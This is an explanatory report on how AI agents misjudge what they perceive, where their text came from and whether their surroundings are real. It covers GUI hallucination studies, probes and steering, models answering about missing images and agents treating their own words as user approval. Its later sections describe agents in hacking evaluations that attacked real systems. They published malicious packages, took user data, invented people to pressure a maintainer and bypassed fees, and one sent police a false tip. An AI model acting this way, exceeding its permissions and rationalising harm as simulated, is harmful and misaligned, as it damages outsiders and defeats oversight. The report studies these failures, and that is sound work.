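MIRAGE-Bench gives agents screens as text, but many agents work from screenshots and have to recognise the buttons in an image. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected failures of such agents and grouped them into eight types. Four are errors of perception, in which the agent mistakes the overall state of the screen, sees an element that is not there, misidentifies an element's properties, or gets the relation between elements wrong. The other four are errors of reasoning, in which the agent ignores an instruction, contradicts its context, reasons illogically, or invents a fact.

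Their formal definition takes account of what the agent could have known. Let *s* be the information available to it, π(*a* | *s*) the probability that it chooses action *a*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the result to expect if it takes *a* and then acts as well as that information allows. With *a\** as the best action, *a* is hallucinated when

π(*a* | *s*) > π(*a\** | *s*) and *Q*(*s*, *a\**) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ

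where δ is a tolerance for small mistakes. An agent that fails because the screen hides something important is not at fault under this definition. In practice nobody can compute *Q* for a real application, so human experts who see only what the agent saw take the place of the optimal policy.

The formula does not refer to the agent's beliefs, so an agent that reads a payment form perfectly but prefers "Cancel" to "Confirm Payment" because of bad planning would meet both conditions. Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error, so a "hallucination rate" under one definition may count failures that the other leaves out.

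Jin and colleagues also tried to reduce these errors by training three small agents on 9,000 examples. In each example, the agent describes what it sees, relates it to the task, decides, acts, and then checks its action against its reasoning. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element in a screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 22.6% to 31.3% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 43.8% to 48.8%. A modest amount of training can reduce misreading, although both models still missed the right element in more than half the cases.

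### Inside a model that invents a button

Agents sometimes click on things that do not exist, even when they have a complete list of the available actions. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The model worked on live websites, and at each step its prompt listed the actions available on the page and included an instruction to choose only from them. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list and were counted as hallucinated.

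In one task, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a search box that was not among the listed options, although it could have opened the "Shop" menu. Most of the invented elements were similar "Search", "Find" or "Explore" controls that would have suited the model's plan. The team also removed the valid action the model had chosen from the list and ran the step again. The model then invented an action in 38% of cases and chose another listed action in the rest.

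The team next trained probes on the activations in each of the model's 28 layers. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated action above a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time (chance is 50%). The activations therefore carried information about the error before the model made it. Probes placed closer to the element's name did better.

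To test whether this signal affects behaviour, the team used steering, as in the Simhi experiments, to push the activations towards the "valid" side of the probe. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the point where the model starts to specify the element. There, it turned 85% of hallucinated actions into valid ones and 7% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of hallucinated actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. However, "valid" only means that the action is on the list, so a corrected click may still be useless for the task.

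Aghzal and colleagues do not regard this as a full explanation. When they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the same steering vector corrected only 58% of hallucinations. The vector had evidently captured something about the prompt's layout as well as the error. They also looked for the components responsible. The best of the many combinations they adjusted corrected 8.9% of hallucinations and spoiled 2.4% of valid actions. Amplifying a single component produced invalid actions, but these were often nonsense, unlike the plausible "Search" boxes that the model invents by itself.

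The experiments found a signal that predicts the error and can be used to change it, but they did not identify the mechanism that produces it. They used one small model, so the result may not carry over to larger agents.

### Documents and images that never arrived

An agent can also describe something it never received. An upload may fail, a scanned PDF may contain no readable text, or a link may lead to a login page. If nothing in the context shows that the material is missing, the agent can guess its likely contents from the request.

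OpenAI tested whether its models would answer questions about missing images by removing all the images from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Later models did worse on a similar test, reported in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which separated prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer from lenient ones. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer in about 34% of cases under either kind of prompt. GPT-5.2 did so in 88.8% of cases when the rules were strict, as in "Only output an integer", and in 54% when they were lenient.

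According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized the output rule over saying that it could not answer. This explains the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not the rise from 34% to 54% under lenient rules. In a separate test where every call to the web browser returned an error, GPT-5.2 gave a deceptive answer in only 9.1% of cases. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an error message, unlike a missing image, puts evidence of the failure in the model's context.

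*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that models answer questions about missing images because their training data never include such questions, so training does not teach them what to do. The model then answers as if it had the image that the question makes most likely. Many questions also reveal much of the answer, so a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it. Across the ten domains studied, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. More data of the same kind would not remove the problem in domains where the gain is small.

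The invented image may also be biased. People tend to publish pictures that show something noteworthy, so the paper predicts that the model's invented descriptions will include noteworthy findings. An assistant asked about a medical scan that failed to upload might be more likely to report a disease than to report that the patient is healthy.

Readers cannot easily detect these answers from the text. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study unrelated to MIRAGE-Bench, found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of absent images and their descriptions of real ones. Even correct answers came with reasoning about visual details that did not exist. *Mirage Probes* (2026) raises the possibility that a model receives the image and still answers from the question alone. The output does not reveal this, so the study compares each model's answers with and without the image as an indirect sign. For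 the same reason, an accurate summary of a file is weak evidence that the agent read it.

### How a false belief spreads through an agent's work

An agent can make an ordinary mistake and then treat it as established fact. In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to back up a customer database and then delete all records older than five years.

1. The agent runs a command that exports the database and passes the result to a compression program. The export fails because the password has expired. The compression program receives no data but runs normally, and the shell by default reports only the status of the last program in such a chain. The output therefore contains one line about the password and an exit code of 0, which normally means success.
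2. The agent goes by the exit code and writes, "The backup completed successfully."
3. It lists the folder to make sure. A file called "customers-backup" is there, with a size of 20 bytes. The agent notes that the file exists and writes, "Backup verified."
4. The context is nearly full, so the harness asks the model for a summary. The summary reads, "Backup of customer database created and verified. Next: delete old records." It leaves out the password error and the file size.
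5. The agent continues from the summary. The user's condition appears to have been met, so it logs in with an administrator account that still works and deletes 40,000 records.
6. The agent reports that it has removed the old records and that a verified backup is available. A week later the user asks a new session to restore one customer, and that session starts from the saved report. When it finds nothing in the backup, it concludes that the customer never existed.

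In the first three steps, the password error and the file size both gave the agent evidence against its belief. Checking the folder made matters worse, because the agent tested only whether a file existed, not whether it contained the data. The word "verified" then made the claim look better supported.

The experiments support parts of this sequence. The household agents that Wang and colleagues studied kept believing that an action had worked after seeing that it had failed, much as in steps 2 and 3. Aghzal and colleagues found that web agents copy from their own past actions. In about half of the valid steps, the model reused an element from an earlier step. Scrambling the list of available actions in those cases did not change the model's choice, because it could take the element from its history. An agent that relies on its history in this way will repeat false entries as readily as true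 ones.

None of these studies tested summaries, so step 4 is inferred from how compaction works, not from a measured rate. After that step, every statement in the context indicates that the backup exists. The only contrary evidence is on the disk, where the file is still 20 bytes long.

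## Telling outside information from one's own words

In the example of the failed backup, a later session would read the agent's own word "verified" as established fact. People have a similar problem when they try to remember whether they locked the door or only meant to. Psychologists call making this distinction reality monitoring and have studied it for decades. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do anything similar.

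### How people judge where a memory came from

People understand events partly by filling in details from general knowledge, so they can easily add something that did not happen. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye wanted to know what keeps this process from producing fabrications.

In the account that Johnson, Raye and others developed, a memory carries no label showing where it came from, so people infer its source from its qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and context, such as the time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it might attribute it to the radio instead of television. People also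 use their knowledge of the world. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* points out that a memory of a flying pig must be imaginary because pigs cannot fly.

These cues are only typical, so they sometimes mislead. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled something they had seen. Someone who saw a tennis ball and imagined an orange might later remember seeing both. People made more of these errors when they had seen more objects that resembled the imagined one.

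The opposite error also occurs. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes a classic experiment in which the psychologist Perky showed people faint pictures of objects while asking them to describe those objects. The participants mistook the pictures for their own mental images. Psychologists call this kind of judgement "reality testing" when it is made during perception and not from memory. The term is also used more broadly for checking any belief against evidence.

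### How far the comparison with models goes

A language model also has to work out who produced a piece of text, and resemblance can mislead it too. Otherwise, the two cases differ in several ways.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, note that a person's thoughts do not arrive through the ears, whereas a model receives its own reasoning and everyone else's words in the same stream. This difference gives people an advantage in telling the two apart, but the model's stream contains role tags, which are labels that human memories lack. A model can also reread the original text as long as it stays in the context, while a person has to reconstruct the event from memory.

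Some agents also lose the trace of the mental work behind an idea, which people use to recognise the idea as their own. Young, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, found that many systems delete a model's chain of thought from the context when the user sends a new message, although some recent models keep it by default. The travel agent that assumed a budget of 500 euros might have reasoned, "The user gave no budget, so I'll assume 500." If the software deletes that reasoning but keeps an itinerary headed "Budget: 500 euros", the context no longer shows that the figure was a guess.

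### Recognising one's own words

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a human test of reality monitoring for six open-weight models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, and two sizes of Gemma 3, with each Gemma size in both a standard version and a version trained to run at lower numerical precision. In half of the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to generate the second. It then rated how closely the words were related, labeled the second word "external" or "internal", and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

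In the first experiment, the models judged each word straight away, either in the same reply or over four consecutive turns. All six recognised their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9%, for the smaller standard Gemma model in the four-turn version, to 100%.

The perfect score may show only that the model could look back at the prompt, which contained both words of a pair when the second was supplied and only one when the model had to invent the second. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the result the same way. A preference for answering "internal" would also raise the score, and the smaller Gemma model gave that answer even for about half of the supplied words.

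Some errors on words the user supplied began with copying, before the model judged the source. When the smaller Gemma model did the whole task in one reply, it failed to copy the supplied word in 63.2% of trials. If a model replaces the user's word with its own, it is unclear which answer about the source should count as correct. In the 53 trials where the Gemma model copied the word, it always identified the source correctly. When the task was spread over four turns, it copied much more reliably but identified the source of only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly. Copying errors therefore explain its mistakes only in the single-reply format.

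In the second experiment, the models worked through a list of 10 or 20 word pairs before judging where the second word of each pair came from. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. Earlier, they had been more accurate on their own words.

This does not mean that the models remembered supplied words better. A model that answers "external" four times out of five, whatever the word, will score 80% on supplied words and 20% on its own without being able to tell them apart. The average of the two actual scores is 57.4%, not far above the 50% that a coin toss would achieve. A standard measure separates the ability to discriminate from a preference for one answer:

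*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of its own words that the model calls internal, *F* is the share of supplied words that it calls internal, and *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. If the model calls both kinds of word internal equally often, *d*′ is 0. Without feedback, most of the models had a *d*′ close to 0. One version of Gemma called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a *d*′ of 2.01 on the shorter list and 1.62 on the longer one.

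The poor results are surprising because text in a model's context does not fade like a memory. To answer correctly, a model had to find the pair and check whether the second word appeared in the user's message. Checking its own reply did not help, because every second word appeared there, whether the model had copied it or invented it. The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the earliest pairs could have dropped out of the context if a conversation exceeded that length. But doubling the length of the list barely changed the gap between the two scores, which suggests that this was not the main cause.

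Telling the models after each answer whether it was right brought both scores to about 57%. The average hardly moved, so overall the feedback mainly changed which answer the models preferred. Individual models reacted very differently. The smaller standard Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers, with a *d*′ of −0.95 on the shorter list. Llama 3.3's *d*′ improved to 2.28 on that list, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Across all models, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale between right and wrong answers, so a safeguard that relied on stated confidence would have caught almost none of these errors.

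The test shows that a model's perfect score on text it has just written does not predict its performance later in a conversation. Because the test used isolated words and relatively small models, it does not measure how well a leading agent tracks the sources in a long log.

### Reporting an inserted concept as something seen

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested content that existed only in the activations, unlike the word-pair test, where everything the model produced was in the text. The researchers studied six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used concept injection, a form of steering in which the added vector represents a concept such as "dog". Because they know which concept they added, they can check the model's report against it.

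To obtain the vector for a concept, they recorded the model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. They subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words and scaled the result to length 1, which gives *v*. During a trial they replaced each activation *h* with

*h* + α‖*h*‖*v*

so that α = 0.2 adds a vector 20% as long as the original activation. They did this only while the model was writing its answer, so neither the image nor the question contained the concept.

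The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" separate from the image. The model had to name the main object it saw, report whether it detected an injected thought, and name that thought. A report counted as correct only if the model detected the injection, named the right concept and did not list it as visible.

With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B gave a correct report in 34.7% of 150 trials. Several controls suggest that this was more than luck:

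- Without an injection, the model claimed to detect one in only 3 of 972 trials.
- It never reported an injection when the researchers added a random vector of the same relative strength.
- The injection might simply have made the concept's name more likely to come out. The researchers therefore repeated it while asking for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. The model gave the exact word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% in the main test.
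- The injection did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions whose answer was no.

None of the other five models showed a comparable ability. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of the injections but identified the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials.

Even Gemma-3-27B did not reliably distinguish the injected concept from the contents of the image. In 22.7% of the same trials it listed the concept as visible in the blank image, and at twice the injection strength it did so in 51%. When the image showed a real object, correct reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Removing the prompt's sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image reduced correct reports to 10.0% and raised false sightings to 65%.

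When the prompt asked about the injection before the image, the model gave no correct reports. The researchers then steered it towards reporting an injection, and correct reports rose to 38.7%. The model evidently had access to the concept but had failed to report it. The same steering did not help under another prompt, where the model often listed the concept as visible.

The model also made the opposite error. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the images of objects. The "thoughts" it reported were associations with the images, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog.

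The researchers also added concepts to the activations that represent the image, using vectors derived from pictures. At one layer, the model reported seeing the concept in nearly half of the trials and detected an injection in at most 2%. Random vectors added in the same place led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, so it could detect a disturbance there but treated meaningful ones as part of the picture. This is weaker evidence that the model confuses sources, because those activations are its only access to the image, and changing them is much like changing the picture. The false sightings in the main test are stronger evidence because the concept was added only while the model wrote its answer.

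Adding a concept to the image activations also affected ordinary captions, leading the model to mention an absent object in 87% of its captions for 108 photographs. But when asked directly whether the object was in the photograph, the model said yes in at most 19% of cases, up from 7% without the added concept. A check that relies on yes-or-no questions could therefore miss most of these errors. The experiment does not show how often models invent objects in this way without interference.

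### Judging a source by its style

Role tags could solve part of the problem if models relied on them. Ye and colleagues tested whether models do, using their role probes, which were trained to recognise the tags and not the wording. They applied the probes to a gardening conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% after the researchers removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the probe gave the same passages only a 2% probability of coming from the user. Phrases typical of the model's reasoning, such as "The user wants", apparently affected the model's activations in the same way as the reasoning tag.

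The result also held for users' messages. The team took the users' messages from 200 real conversations and placed them inside tags that mark tool output. In four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user and at most a 20% probability of coming from a tool. The wrong tags lowered the probability for "user" by only 3 to 12 percentage points compared with the correct ones, so the style of the text had much more effect than the tags.

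Ye and colleagues compare judging a text's source by its style instead of its tag to guessing a stranger's profession from their clothes and way of speaking instead of checking their ID. The guess is usually right because style and tag usually agree, but forged text can exploit the cases where they disagree. Agents obeyed planted commands more often when the probes assigned a higher probability that those commands came from the user.

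The probes do not prove that a model has lost track of the tags, because it may store that information in a form they do not detect. The four models were also moderate in size, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b separates its roles more cleanly than most. Still, the probe's readings are linked to the agent's behaviour, which suggests that the model uses what the probe detects. If so, an agent could mistake its own words for the user's only because it wrote them in the user's style.

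### When an agent approves its own request

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes an exchange from January 2026 in which Dwyer, a programmer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos. The agent listed them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent attributed the instruction to Dwyer, replying, "Ha, no that was your message!"

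By April, other users had described similar cases, which Dwyer collected in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). One agent asked whether it should commit its progress (save its changes to the project's history), then treated its own answer as the user's approval. Young saw Claude Code write messages beginning with "Human:" and follow the instructions in them while it monitored training runs unattended.

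One possible explanation is a fault in the harness. If the harness wrongly stores the agent's text as a user message, the agent has good reason to believe that the user wrote it, because the text is labelled that way in its context. Dwyer favoured this explanation at first because the agent seemed so sure that the user had written the message.

The other explanation is a fault in the model. The harness labels the text correctly as the agent's own, but the model later takes it for the user's because it sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues interpret these cases in this way. Several tests could tell the two explanations apart:

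| Test | Result if the harness is at fault | Result if the model is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the exact text sent to the model | The approval has a user tag | The approval has the agent's own tag |
| Correct any wrong tags and resample | The agent stops treating the approval as the user's | The agent still treats it as the user's |
| Keep the tags and reword the approval in the agent's usual style | Little changes | The error becomes rarer |
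| Run the same model in a different harness | The error disappears | The error persists |

The published reports are mainly screenshots and excerpts, which show what the user saw and not the tagged text the model received. The agent's insistence that the user had written the message fits both explanations.

Some details suggest that the model was at fault. A wrong label cannot explain why the agent wrote "Please deploy", since that is a user's request and not something an agent would normally say to itself. Dwyer later added that people had reported similar errors with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation was close to the maximum context length. These reports weaken the case for a fault specific to Claude Code, although several products could have similar bugs.

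A fault in the harness is still possible, because such faults can easily look like model failures. In a separate case, Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic traced the problem to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and engineers at first had trouble reproducing it.

The two faults can also occur together. In May 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, had offered several options and then acted on the reply "I choose B", which the user had never sent. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor was prompting the model to continue after it had finished, and the model was writing user-message tags into its own output. Because the editor did not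 neutralise those tags, the model's text could pass for a real user message. Separate provenance labels that the model cannot write would address this weakness.

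## Judging whether the surroundings are real or simulated

The office assistant that mistook a live database for a practice copy was hypothetical, but in 2026 several agents mistook real computer systems for parts of an exercise and attacked them.

### Five incidents

All five incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into practice computers and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure a model's hacking skills. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents, covering seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. It had told the agents they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

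- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the agent used to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
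- An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement it broke into an unrelated company's systems, and it stopped once it recognised the company as real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It later entered an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

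The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the programmer who maintained it. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

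The agents were not all wrong about the same thing:

| Agent | What it took the target for | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Part of a simulated internet | The internet was real |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' practice machines, inside a replica of the internet | The internet and the machines were real |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company had no part in it |
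| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | They belonged to an outsider |
| Mythos 5 (AISI) | A staged character | The maintainer was a real person |

Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic had told the agents that they were offline, so they arguably had good reason to think that whatever they reached was simulated. That instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 made a similar mistake at AISI, which had intentionally given it internet access. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the agents' reasoning was biased.

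Both organisations have arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026, so nearly all the evidence comes from the company that made most of the models involved and the institute that ran one of the evaluations.

### The same evidence in and out of context

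To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool result from the PyPI run to a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the rest of the run. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. In its reasoning, it described the results as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether they were real for 27%.

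The two figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic asked the fresh copies a direct question, whereas in the original run it counted remarks the model made unprompted. Unlike the fresh copies, the model in the original run also knew that the exercise was supposed to be offline, which was a legitimate reason to doubt that its surroundings were real. But that knowledge should mainly have affected its overall conclusion. A doctor who is almost certain that a patient has flu should still count a negative test as evidence against it, even if the diagnosis stays the same. Mythos 5 could likewise have noted that a result looked real while still thinking a simulation more likely overall, but it almost never noted this.

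The agent came closest to recognising that its surroundings were real near the beginning, when it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. In its next step, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong. According to Anthropic's July account, it then rejected the idea that the environment was real because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates (digital proofs of a website's identity), and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment. When security scanners later installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

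The internal research model was more careful and spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. A security certificate matched the genuine one, but a well-known public storage folder seemed to be missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

This model's original reasoning classed 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to point to the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, 75% of the replays ended in "simulation", so the original verdict was not a fluke. Longer deliberation evidently does not guarantee a fair reading of the evidence. The contrast between 31% and Mythos 5's 1% probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because the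 31% covers only a stretch in which the model was explicitly debating the question.

AISI found a similar pattern when it replayed its own incident with simulated tools. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, had Claude Opus 5 read the tool calls and results from 25 of these replays without Mythos 5's reasoning. In 18 of them, Opus 5 judged that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence for a link in only one. Over the same replays, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated.

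### How much evidence should change an agent's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a clue should shift a belief. The agent starts with odds and multiplies them by the clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the surroundings are real than if they are simulated:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, because its instructions describe one. It then finds several independent clues, each ten times more likely in the real world than in a simulation.

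| Clues | Odds, real to simulated | Probability of real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |

An agent that starts out more confident that its surroundings are simulated will take longer to change its mind, but it can still do so. In Anthropic's first review, models had broken into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An agent that started with those odds of being in a real environment would still reach 81% after five such clues. Those starting odds are also too low, since some other runs may have had live internet access without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various misconfigured test environments, although none of these incidents compromised outside systems.

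Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them on the real internet, so a strong initial belief cannot by itself justify its conclusion that it was in a simulation. The agent would also need a reason to think the clues were uninformative. An "elaborate simulation" would provide one, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce the same results as the real internet, making every likelihood ratio 1.

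This explanation requires a perfect replica, which is much less likely to exist than an ordinary exercise network. If the 99 parts for "simulation" are split into 98 for an ordinary network and one for a perfect replica, three clues reduce the ordinary network from 98 parts to 0.098, while the replica and the real internet keep one part each. The probability of "real" rises to about 48%, and more clues of this kind cannot push it above 50%. If the replica starts with only a hundredth of a part, the same three clues raise the probability of "real" to 90%.

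The dispute therefore depends on how plausible a replica was. A language model can improvise replies from any website an agent visits, so a simulation doesn't require a copy of the whole internet, which would be absurdly expensive to build for one hacking exercise. Evaluators do use models in this way, so an agent has some reason to consider the possibility. It should then look for contradictions, which improvised replies are likely to contain. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation. In one answer, Mythos 5 instead treated the agreement of several sites on the date as a sign of a well-made fake.

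### Clues that overlap or show nothing

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. Suppose an agent checks the certificates of three websites through the same connection. If a single intermediary could have forged all three, they amount to little more than one clue. The probability that the surroundings are real is then closer to the 9% for one clue than to the 91% for three independent clues.

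An agent can mistake several weak signs for strong evidence that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether a software project's maintainer was real and listed 15 invalid arguments from the answers. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Others were that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools (83%) and that the maintainer approved changes within about a minute of proposing them (45%). All three are what one would expect from a person who uses AI tools, as many human programmers do, so even together they do little to distinguish a real maintainer from a staged one.

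Some of the arguments were circular. In 34% of answers, the model reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 21%, it noted that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise. Mythos 5 had found the project by searching for that theme, so a match was likely no matter who ran the project.

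The date appeared in 12% of answers. A model's training data end before people start using the model, so if it treats those data as current, the present date always seems to be in the future. The same gap may explain why it doesn't recognize genuine certificate authorities. An agent that counts such mismatches as evidence of a simulation will become more likely to mistake the real world for one the longer it is in use.

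All 15 arguments were for the maintainer being simulated. The team saw no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, although other models often gave that answer. Carelessness alone should produce mistakes in both directions, so the pattern is better evidence of bias than any single bad argument. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning and thinks the likely motivation is a push to complete the assigned task.

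### Why a small chance is enough to stop

An agent can have reason to leave a target alone even if it believes the target is probably simulated. The penalty rule for wrong answers also applies to attacks, so the worse a mistake would be, the surer the agent must be before it acts. If the harm of hitting a real target is 1,000 times the benefit of attacking a simulated one, an attack is justified only when the chance that the target is real is below about 0.1%. An agent that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation is already at ten times that limit. When Anthropic interrupted a replay of the PyPI run and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5%.

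The number of decisions matters too. If an agent attacks whenever it is 99% sure that the target is simulated, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated, about one in 100 of those attacks will still hit someone real. Developers run hundreds of thousands of these exercises.

This limit does not rule out hacking exercises. When the organisers supply an address, the chance that it belongs to a stranger can be far below 0.1%. The chance rises when the agent looks for other targets, so it should check who owns them. Anthropic's instructions made this harder by not stating which systems were in scope.

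An agent that is unsure whether its surroundings are real or simulated can also choose steps that would be acceptable in either case. In five places, Mythos 5's reasoning noted instead that its next step would *work* in either case. None of these remarks came while it was considering a harmful action, but they suggest that it treated the question mainly as a practical one.

### A real target and an imagined permission

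Better recognition of real systems would not have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, whose reasoning already described the company's website and its 433 users as real. When Anthropic inserted questions into the transcript, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model itself was authorised to access the system. Asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated company. On any reasonable estimate of the harm, a 25% chance that the company was unrelated was far too high to justify continuing.

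Replays confirmed that permission was the deciding factor. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays of the unedited transcript. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old barely changed the rate (67%), but adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%. Unprompted, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

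The early version of Opus 4.6 also reached a harmful conclusion without ever describing its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. For both models, the useful check would have been to ask who had put the machine in scope.

The same distinction helps with later cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers this behaviour significantly less severe than the hacking incidents.

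Getting around a fee is a breach of permission even when an agent knows the site is real, so that behaviour resembles Opus 4.7's error more than Mythos 5's. The tip form is different, because the harm of a submission depends on whether anyone receives it. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. This would have been harmless on a practice page, but the page was live, so the police were sent false information about a killing. Anthropic has since restricted some types of internet access during testing.

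### Where the bias may come from

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but one possible cause is a habit learned in training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so agents in training are often right to conclude that they are in one. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure, which would make them badly wrong on the real internet.

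Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of episodes during Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It once paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it reasoned, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. The cases clustered in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution impossible.

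The rate of the excuse in those tasks fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Claude Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but took far fewer harmful actions than Mythos 5 in later tests. How often a model uses the excuse in training is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do afterwards.

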